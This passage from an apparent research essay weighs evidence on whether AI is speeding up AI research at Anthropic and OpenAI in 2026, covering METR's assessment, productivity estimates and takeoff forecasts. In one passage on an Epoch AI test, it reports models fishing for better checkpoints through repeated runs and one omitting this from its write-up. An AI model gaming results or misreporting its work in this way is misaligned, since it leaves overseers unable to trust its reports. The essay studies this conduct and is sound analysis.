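| Measurement artefact | The bend depends on the test text or tokenizer | Bends only if they measure in the same way | Depends on the measurement |

The difference between the two companies supports the backlog explanation, because we would expect it if OpenAI had been held up and Anthropic had not. But a backlog at OpenAI doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss seems to have started falling faster. Larger training runs may not explain it either. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said after Kaplan's post that the company had trained most of this year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, often far fewer, and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figure. This suggests that better training recipes mattered a lot at Anthropic, but it doesn't show whether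 people or AI found them.

The timing makes it hard to credit AI with the start of the bend. A base model that came out in February or March 2026 and took three or four months to train must have had most of its recipe settled by late 2025, so researchers would have developed it with even earlier AI models. Even in March 2026, AI was completing only about 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with high-level supervision. OpenAI's share could have been higher, but probably not high enough to make research several times faster.

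The delay may be longer for pretraining than for other research. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* that better algorithms take three to six months longer to show up in pretraining than in later stages of training. Researchers also need time to learn to use a new AI model well. In May 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

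AI's help is a more plausible explanation for the later part of the fall in loss. By August, the share at Anthropic had reached 26%, and in the autumn both companies trained models with even lower losses. But if gw is right that there was a two-year backlog, it might not have run out by then, so we can't yet use these models to distinguish between the two explanations.

Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. nostalgebraist notes that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents weren't good enough then, and suspects that Anthropic's acceleration in the index in late 2025 came from the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic made later. This argument is about ability, and reinforcement learning can't explain a fall in pretraining loss. But it does show that a company can suddenly double its pace for reasons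 other than help from AI.

The faster fall in loss doesn't show that AI caused it, because the losses would look the same whether people or AI had found the improvements. Concluding that AI was the cause requires assuming that OpenAI's researchers couldn't have found the improvements in time without it, which is the point in question. AI probably contributed, and its share of the credit may well have grown during the year. To estimate that share, we would need to know how much compute each model used, when each training run began, which changes lowered the loss, and how much AI contributed to each change.

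### An avalanche of pretraining advances

Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances, like the one AI has brought about in mathematics, is conceivable in pretraining as soon as 2027. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to the discoveries. This would be much closer to self-improvement than anything in the data so far, because the advances would produce better base models, which could then help find further advances.

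The faster fall in loss makes the date credible for at least one part of the forecast. At the post-2026 rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's next window, 0.68 to 0.70, in five to six months, compared with about three to three and a half years at the earlier rate. Reaching that window would take roughly six to twelve times as much effective compute, assuming a scaling exponent of 0.15 and a loss floor of 0.5. But if the recent fall came mostly from a backlog, it could slow at any time.

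The success in mathematics is weaker support. It shows that a model with a loss of about 0.76 can produce original ideas, some of them better than anything experts had found. But a computer can check a proof, whereas researchers can only test whether a new pretraining method works at scale by training models with it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports an interview, published on 7 December, in which Pachocki said that models help researchers turn ideas into working results but do not yet drive a research programme. An avalanche in 2027 would therefore require AI to do a part of the work that it was not doing at the end of 2026.

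Companies can also choose to slow down. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. If rival companies accept Pachocki's proposed limits, the curve could flatten in 2027 even if AI has become very good at pretraining research.

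## Do higher scores on research tasks mean faster AI research?

A rapid increase in AI-made discoveries would require models to speed up research as a whole, including the parts that tests leave out. Most of the AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* predicted that AI research would become significantly faster once models could solve the engineering tests that existed then. Models have since solved many of them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Scores on CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce published results from the original code and data, rose from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months.

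These scores are good evidence that AI can do more of the work. The effect on the pace of research depends on how much of the work AI can do, how long people spend checking the results, and what they do with the time they save.

### How much one faster task speeds up the whole

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent on coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster. Coding now takes 4 hours and everything else still takes 60, so the project takes 64 hours, which is only about 1.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only about 1.67 times faster.

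In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is ten times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

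A large gain on one kind of task can therefore produce only a small gain overall. But even if automating 40% of the work has little effect, automating the rest could have a much larger one. Increasing the automated share from 90% to 99% raises the maximum overall speedup from 10 times to 100 times.

At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck once staff were producing much more code. Staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

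Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, so it can underestimate the speedup. If code takes much less time to write, researchers can write more of it to save effort elsewhere, for instance by running ten versions of an experiment instead of working out which one is best. Kwa (2026) models this with a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics. If coding takes up 40% of researchers' time and they produce ten times as much code in that time, their research output rises by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Amdahl's law gives about 1.6 for the same improvement in coding. Research could speed up by either factor, depending on how well extra code can replace other work.

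### AI writes over 80% of the code

People now write less than a fifth of Anthropic's code, but this doesn't show that coding is more than five times faster, because people also spend time directing and checking the AI. An engineer who spends an hour checking code that would have taken an hour to write has saved no time, even though AI wrote all of it.

The share of code written by AI also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. Kwa thinks AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when each contributor merged about 2.5 times as much code as before AI. By the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged 8 times as much as before AI.

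The amount of code is a better guide. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, so eight times the code implies √8, or about 2.8, times the output per researcher. The estimate stays between about 2.6 and 3.1 across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers will shift time away from coding, so producing eight times the code would require AI to make coding more than eight times faster, which would free many hours for other work. If code replaces other work well, researchers will spend more time coding, and part of the eightfold increase will come from those extra hours. The mix of work can't be completely fixed, though, because the amount of code could then have doubled at most.

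The value of each line of code is a less certain part of the estimate. In a 2025 trial by METR, developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.6. If AI increases the number of lines per task at Anthropic by the same factor, the eightfold increase in code falls to about 4.4-fold after adjustment. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and gets a productivity gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times per researcher.

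Some of the new code may also be worth little. The AI safety group Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Even useful code can save less time than it seems to. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says this work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so Claude didn't save the company four years.

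Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Anthropic agrees that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain.

### Passing a test and saving time

A model can pass a coding test with code that isn't good enough to use. In METR's March 2026 study, mentioned earlier, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench.

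Suppose an engineer needs 60 minutes to write a change and 15 minutes to check one written by AI. If the AI's change is unusable, the engineer starts again from scratch. With 80% of changes usable, the average time is 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes, so the engineer works 2.2 times faster. With half of those changes rejected, only 40% are usable, the average time is 51 minutes, and the speed-up falls to less than 1.2. If checking also takes 30 minutes instead of 15, the average is 66 minutes and AI slows the engineer down. (In practice, many rejected changes need only a small repair.)

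METR's 2025 trial directly measured how AI affected developers' speed. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes the slowdown partly to the developers' inexperience with AI.

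The trial is strong evidence that people can misjudge their own speed, but weak evidence about how today's AI affects that speed. The developers used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of under an hour. They were also maintaining software they knew well, and AI might have helped them more with unfamiliar code.

METR had difficulty repeating this kind of study. According to Kwa, developers' preference for using AI had become too strong for a randomised trial. If developers withhold the tasks they expect AI to help with most, the trial will underestimate the speed-up. METR (2026) adds in a progress report that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task is no longer a good measure. An engineer who finishes four tasks in parallel in four hours has done more than one who finishes two tasks in a row in the same time,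 even though each task took twice as long.

### What the 26% figure counts

Anthropic's claim about its own research covers more than code. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed measuring how much AI research is done by AI. As noted earlier, the share of work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

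IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its work. Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including staff messages, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The scale comes from Epoch AI, which had listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. None of the work at Anthropic reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

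A 26-fold rise in this share could mean that research is only 1.35 times faster. That is the speedup if the 26% is a share of the original working time, AI now does that part instantly, and the rest takes as long as before.

The speed-up could be larger because AI also helps with the rest of the work. Suppose the 26% that AI leads takes a tenth of its former time, the 64% that is collaborative takes half, and the remaining 10% takes as long as before. The total time is then 0.026 + 0.32 + 0.10, or about 45% of what it was, which makes research about 2.2 times faster. Most of the time saved comes from the collaborative work, which the 26% figure doesn't include.

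AI can also change which tasks a company takes on, and a reader of Redwood Research's blog objects that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for this. Suppose people do 74 tasks in both March and August, and in August AI also does 26 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done. AI now does 26% of the tasks, but the important research moves no faster. Anthropic drew its tasks from July, when AI could already have changed the mix of work in this way.

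The rise is still good evidence that AI can handle many more kinds of research work on its own than it could in early 2026. But the exact percentage is less certain because Claude models did the rating, and working out the research speed-up from it requires knowing how long each kind of task takes with and without AI.

### When AI runs the whole project

Fully automating research projects would matter more than using AI to help with individual tasks, because full automation would also remove the bottlenecks between tasks. Experiments with full automation so far include one striking success and several failures.

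The success was Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher. In April 2026, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scored 60% and the strong model 80%, a method that reached 70% would have closed half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves.

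The agents had several times as many working hours as the two researchers, but they cost only about $22 an hour. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The experiment therefore supports the claim that AI can search for solutions to a well-defined problem faster than people can, but gives weaker support to the claim that AI can produce methods that improve the next generation of models.

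*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test by Epoch AI, which gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a way of improving a model after pretraining. Epoch compared the results with a recent method, devised by people and unknown to the models, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of that method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's did not improve performance. On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its technique made training much slower and seems to have been copied from earlier work.

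Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left them out of its write-up. This adds to the work of using AI for research, because people would have to check every result.

Lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation, because two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, didn't match the human method either, even though they had probably seen it in training. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. The test involved only one human method, though, and they say recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

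In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors judged the agents' papers and rejected both. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most other tests cover only narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, but they illustrate that agents can do everything a coding test measures and still not produce good research.

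The evidence from peer review is more favourable. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system that came up with an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a machine-learning workshop. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so the standard was fairly low.

Epoch AI's test also had a clear score, so having one doesn't explain the difference between the successes and the failures. The standards of comparison also differed, since Anthropic's agents had to beat two people working for a week, while Epoch AI's had to match a successful published method. AI may already do better work than a researcher does in a typical week and still not match the occasional ideas that make models much better.

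AI's research judgment seems to be improving. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and asked models to propose the next step. A Claude judge preferred the best model's proposal 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the 64% doesn't show that AI generally makes better research decisions than people. As of 30 November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reports that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

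### Which figures bear on takeoff

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives several signs that agents have changed daily work at the company. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

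None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. Agent-workdays count effort, so a day spent on a failed idea adds as much to the total as a day spent on a successful one. OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025, so some of the extra experiments would probably have happened without agents. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it doesn't expect the overall pace to rise as fast as these metrics.

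A more direct way to estimate the speed-up is to ask researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The developers in METR's trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their true gain would be about 2.7 times. This is close to Kwa's estimate, but people at Anthropic may misjudge their speed by a different amount. In a report on its own survey, METR (2026) says it is difficult to tell how much surveys overestimate productivity.

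Small surveys are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's models had saturated most of the relevant tests, so in February it relied mainly on survey answers from 16 employees to judge that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research, according to METR (2026). METR considered the survey weak evidence, partly because of its size and the way Anthropic framed it.

These measures answer different questions:

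| Measure | Recent result | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | SWE-bench nearly at its maximum | Test tasks completed | Whether the work is usable; the rest of the job |
| Code share | Over 80% at Anthropic | Who wrote the code | How much time it saved |
| Share of research led by AI | 26% at Anthropic | Who did the work | How fast it went; whether it mattered |
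| Agent runtime | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI | Effort by agents | What the effort produced |
| Self-reported output | 4 times as much at Anthropic | People's view of their own productivity | Errors of judgment; waiting for experiments |

The research speed-up matters most for takeoff, because writing more code speeds up the next round of research only if it leads to better models. Estimates also differ on how much more productive researchers must become for a laboratory's progress to double. Kwa uses a formula in which progress depends on compute as well as labour, and finds that they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times. Anthropic thinks it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which would be about 40 times if that gain was fourfold.

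This disagreement matters as much as the errors in the survey. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a true fourfold gain in productivity would make progress 2.1 times faster using Kwa's figure, 1.8 times faster using Redwood Research's and 1.3 times faster using Anthropic's.

Higher scores on research tasks mean faster research if AI saves more time on those tasks than people spend directing and checking it, and if no bottleneck, such as compute or judgment, cancels the gain. The evidence from Anthropic makes some speed-up likely, but its size can't be inferred from a benchmark score or the share of code written by AI. Current figures also don't show whether the next generation of models will remove the remaining bottlenecks.

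AI companies have better evidence, but much of it is secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who had seen that evidence, were unsure how to interpret it.

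## Is AI already the cause of faster AI progress?

Anthropic's redactions matter most for the question METR went there to answer, which is whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Settling it would require comparing actual progress with what the same researchers would have achieved with the same computers but without AI's help. Nobody can observe that alternative, but researchers can check whether and when progress sped up, and what else changed at the time.

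### Did progress speed up?

The most careful public test is Epoch AI's April 2026 study, which compared eight curves on four metrics. The metrics were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and one built from the coding test WeirdML V2. The slowest-growing curve was a single straight line. Most of the others bent upwards, and the fastest was a hyperbola.

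A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of later models. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. The main score was the typical error over the following six months, a period chosen in advance. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out any one model, or a tenth of the period, would have changed which curve predicted best.

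On three of the metrics, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the study shows that progress sped up but doesn't establish exactly how much.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line predicted it best. This could be because companies have not focused their recent training on the test's restrictive conditions. However, the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily go undetected.

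The three metrics that sped up mostly measure maths and programming. Computers can check the answers in both, which makes these skills easier to improve with reinforcement learning, so part of the acceleration may be limited to the skills that companies trained for. AI research involves a lot of programming but also decisions about what to study, and AI may not have sped up as much at those.

Epoch AI's result doesn't suggest that AI caused the change. If AI were speeding up its own development, each improvement would help bring the next one sooner, and the trend would tend to keep bending upwards. Epoch AI's trend instead fits two straight lines, which looks more like a single change in how companies train models. The change also came in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. But in March 2026, AI was completing only about 1% of Anthropic's research work with high-level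 supervision. The study came out the next month, so it could not have detected any later effect.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR was looking for that later effect. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute for each, and Anthropic's analyses of its own speed-up. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its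 unreleased models.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

METR concludes overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes this judgment to most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project. Brinsa also found a discrepancy in Anthropic's statements. In the public version of a report released in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".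 METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The release of a larger model could make a trend look steeper than it is. Anthropic introduced a new class of model, Mythos, in 2026. If Mythos scored much higher only because it was bigger, scores would jump once and then rise at the old pace, but a straight line fitted across the jump would show faster progress throughout. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of public models alone could support this explanation, but that the unreleased models rule it out.

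dprkay redrew METR's graph to allow for both a jump and a change of pace. After the jump, Anthropic's scores rose 1.63 times as fast as before, or 1.69 times if the change of pace began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos. The acceleration therefore survives, but it is smaller. dprkay also warns that the error bars are large enough for the apparent pattern to be noise.

### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

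METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps about 80 percent" in Bot Mutiny's summary. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's help alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, an obvious alternative to AI as the cause, does not explain the acceleration. This is part of METR's public case, but it leaves several other possible causes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also reports that METR cited no decisive evidence.

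According to METR, Anthropic said it had redacted confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. The concern is reasonable, because competitors could copy whatever has worked at Anthropic. METR could disclose which of its findings depended on redacted evidence, but readers still have to rely on its judgment for the most important step. There is some reason to trust that judgment, since METR had seen far more of the data than its critics, and Mowshowitz says its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

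Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause. By dprkay's count, METR quotes eleven of them, two of whom mentioned hiring, and one of those two called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that appears in METR's report only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

Cotra estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double the pace of overall AI progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Keeping up the new pace takes still more labour as the easy improvements run out, and Cotra roughly estimates that a tenfold speed-up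 would be needed today. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

The close agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the previous section's three estimates of how far productivity must rise for progress to double give very different results for a twelvefold gain. Progress would be 4 times as fast using Kwa's estimate, 2.9 times using Redwood Research's and 1.6 times using Anthropic's. Staff reports of a twelvefold gain would therefore have seemed consistent with almost any acceleration that METR was likely to find.

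AI's help looks too small to explain the start of the acceleration. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimates that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast by the time of writing. Even if all research work had sped up this much, progress would have been only about 20% faster at first and 30% faster later, according to Kwa's formula. METR accepts that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its figure of 80% applies only to the current pace.

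This is hard to reconcile with METR's graph, which shows one steady pace from October 2025 onwards. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, the factor from everything else would have had to shrink from about 1.6 to 1.1 to keep the total at 1.9 times the old pace. That could happen if a new training method was running out of easy gains, but it would be a coincidence for the two changes to cancel out. dprkay suspects instead that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. There are too few models to tell which is right.

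### Did Anthropic speed up for the same reason as OpenAI?

nostalgebraist's suspicion, mentioned earlier, is that Anthropic sped up because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. On the public ECI, each company's pace roughly doubled once, and its scores rose in something close to a straight line before and after the change.

The best evidence for this view is that neither company's pace of progress seems to have doubled twice. If Anthropic had gained one doubling from reinforcement learning and another from AI's help, it would be progressing at about four times its original pace. Anyone who credits AI with the 2025 doubling has to explain why reinforcement learning didn't produce a doubling of its own.

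nostalgebraist's account also fits a result that METR found puzzling. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration since October 2025 fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. On nostalgebraist's view, the gap is what we should expect, because OpenAI had already sped up before October 2025, so the industry had less of a change left to show.

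METR's assessment is a partial answer to the objection. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning, the best evidence for testing the objection, and still attributed most of the current pace to AI. But the objection is also about when the acceleration began, and METR agrees that AI was probably not the only cause then. Both sides could be right if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI's help has since become the main cause.

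The late arrival of reinforcement learning also can't explain why Anthropic's pretraining loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026. But the evidence for that faster fall is weak, and a company could improve pretraining and reinforcement learning at the same time without much help from AI.

The explanations should become easier to tell apart if reinforcement learning reaches its limits. In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said they could sustain their rate of scaling it up for only another one or two years, according to Epoch AI. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. An acceleration caused by AI's help should continue past that point.

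There was no clear slowdown at Anthropic by early December. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the AECI, versus 179.4 for the best public model. One commenter calculated that this was on trend. But if Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, its slowdown should come later too, so the result doesn't yet count much against nostalgebraist's argument.

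AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic to some extent. We can conclude that AI is the main reason for the doubled pace only if the redacted evidence favours AI over reinforcement learning, hiring and other causes. METR's judgment makes that plausible for autumn 2026. The conclusion does not hold for late 2025, because the acceleration seems to have begun before AI could have helped enough to cause it.

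Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause, even if this is unproven. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

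### Why doubting AI's help doesn't rule out an explosion

It would be natural to think that if AI did not cause the acceleration, an intelligence explosion becomes less likely. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, shows why this doesn't necessarily follow. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. Higher capability, as measured by the ECI, provides more research labour.
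2. More research labour adds to total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments.
3. More total research effort produces higher capability.

An explosion requires the whole loop to be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating. A weak stage can prevent an explosion, though another stage can compensate if it is unexpectedly strong.

Suppose a company's research effort normally doubles every year, and each doubling brings one year's worth of progress. This year, the company makes two years' worth. If AI's help caused research effort to quadruple, each of the two doublings brought the usual year's worth of progress. But if AI didn't help and effort only doubled, that one doubling brought two years' worth, so the third stage was twice as strong as assumed. The more we doubt that AI provided the extra labour, the more of the extra progress we should attribute to the third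 stage, unless the company also sped up its hiring or the growth of its experiment compute.

Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had thought, because research labour grew a lot while capability rose by only about two years' worth of earlier progress. He thinks the third stage is a bit stronger, since other causes probably contributed in late 2025.

He changed his mind only slightly about the second stage. The pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the most extreme view of compute limits, that extra labour is nearly useless unless compute growth speeds up too. But compute could still limit progress once it is several times as fast as it is today.

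The argument about the third stage needs a qualification, because a higher return on research effort helps sustain a feedback loop only if the return stays high. If Anthropic got two years' worth of progress from one year's effort because it had just adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, the return could fall again once it had made the easy gains. Someone who accepts nostalgebraist's explanation should therefore think research was unusually productive in 2025 and 2026, but need not expect it to be as productive in 2028.

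Davidson concludes that the METR report is strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, which he says "could still go either way". Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress much faster than it is now.

### How far should forecasts move?

The AI Futures Project reacted more strongly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly when a company would choose its AI researchers over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. All of the forecasters now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

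They used several methods, which rely on METR's causal judgment to different degrees.

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues |
| Extend self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 | Staff reports are accurate enough |
| Extend the automation of tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 | Anthropic's ratings measure real automation |
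| Extend the gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 | AI caused the recent speed-up |
| Keep only the runs of their full model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 | METR's estimate of AI's contribution is right |

The earliest date relies most heavily on METR's guess. It also moves later when Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly than in a typical run. But the forecast of 2027 doesn't depend entirely on what caused the acceleration. If AI is improving twice as fast as before and continues to, whatever the reason, it will reach any given level sooner.

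The bigger question is how much to trust such a surprising result. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasters' model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Suppose we start from 4% and assume METR had an 80% chance of reaching its conclusion if the speed-up was real. If METR also had a 10% chance of reaching that conclusion when the speed-up wasn't real, the probability that it is real rises to 25%. If that error rate was only 2%, the probability rises to about 63%. Readers can't easily choose between these two estimates without seeing the redacted evidence. The model's 4% could also have been far too low. The forecasters now think the model was wrong, although they reached no firm conclusion about why.

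The AI Futures Project and Davidson therefore disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Both now expect AI to automate its own research sooner. The AI Futures Project is also fairly confident about what will happen after that, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. But Davidson thinks the report leaves open whether the feedback loop is strong enough.

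### What would separate the explanations?

Anthropic could help show whether hiring sped up progress by publishing how fast its research staff has grown, without revealing how many people it employs. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. If it was already growing that fast before October 2025, hiring is part of the old trend and can't explain why progress sped up. Hiring could explain part of the change if it accelerated, or if the company recruited unusually good people.

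Experiment compute needs a separate check. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company could keep training compute on trend while giving its researchers more chips to test ideas. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, as Cotra assumes, quadrupling experiment compute would make algorithms improve twice as fast without any help from AI. The check again depends on how much faster experiment compute grew after October 2025 than before.

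Comparing companies would test nostalgebraist's objection more directly. If AI's help is the main cause, companies with similarly capable agents should speed up at about the same time, whether they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning early or late. OpenAI should therefore show a second acceleration. Its pretraining loss started to fall much faster in early 2026, but a backlog of human research may explain that.

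OpenAI's public scores don't settle the question either. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 on the ECI in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026. The established pace of 14 points a year would produce a rise of about 5 points over those months, and twice that pace would produce about 10. The actual rise of 6.6 is closer to the old pace, but each score is uncertain by several points. The comparison also covers a period when AI's help was probably still modest. The same comparison for late 2026 and early 2027 would be more informative.

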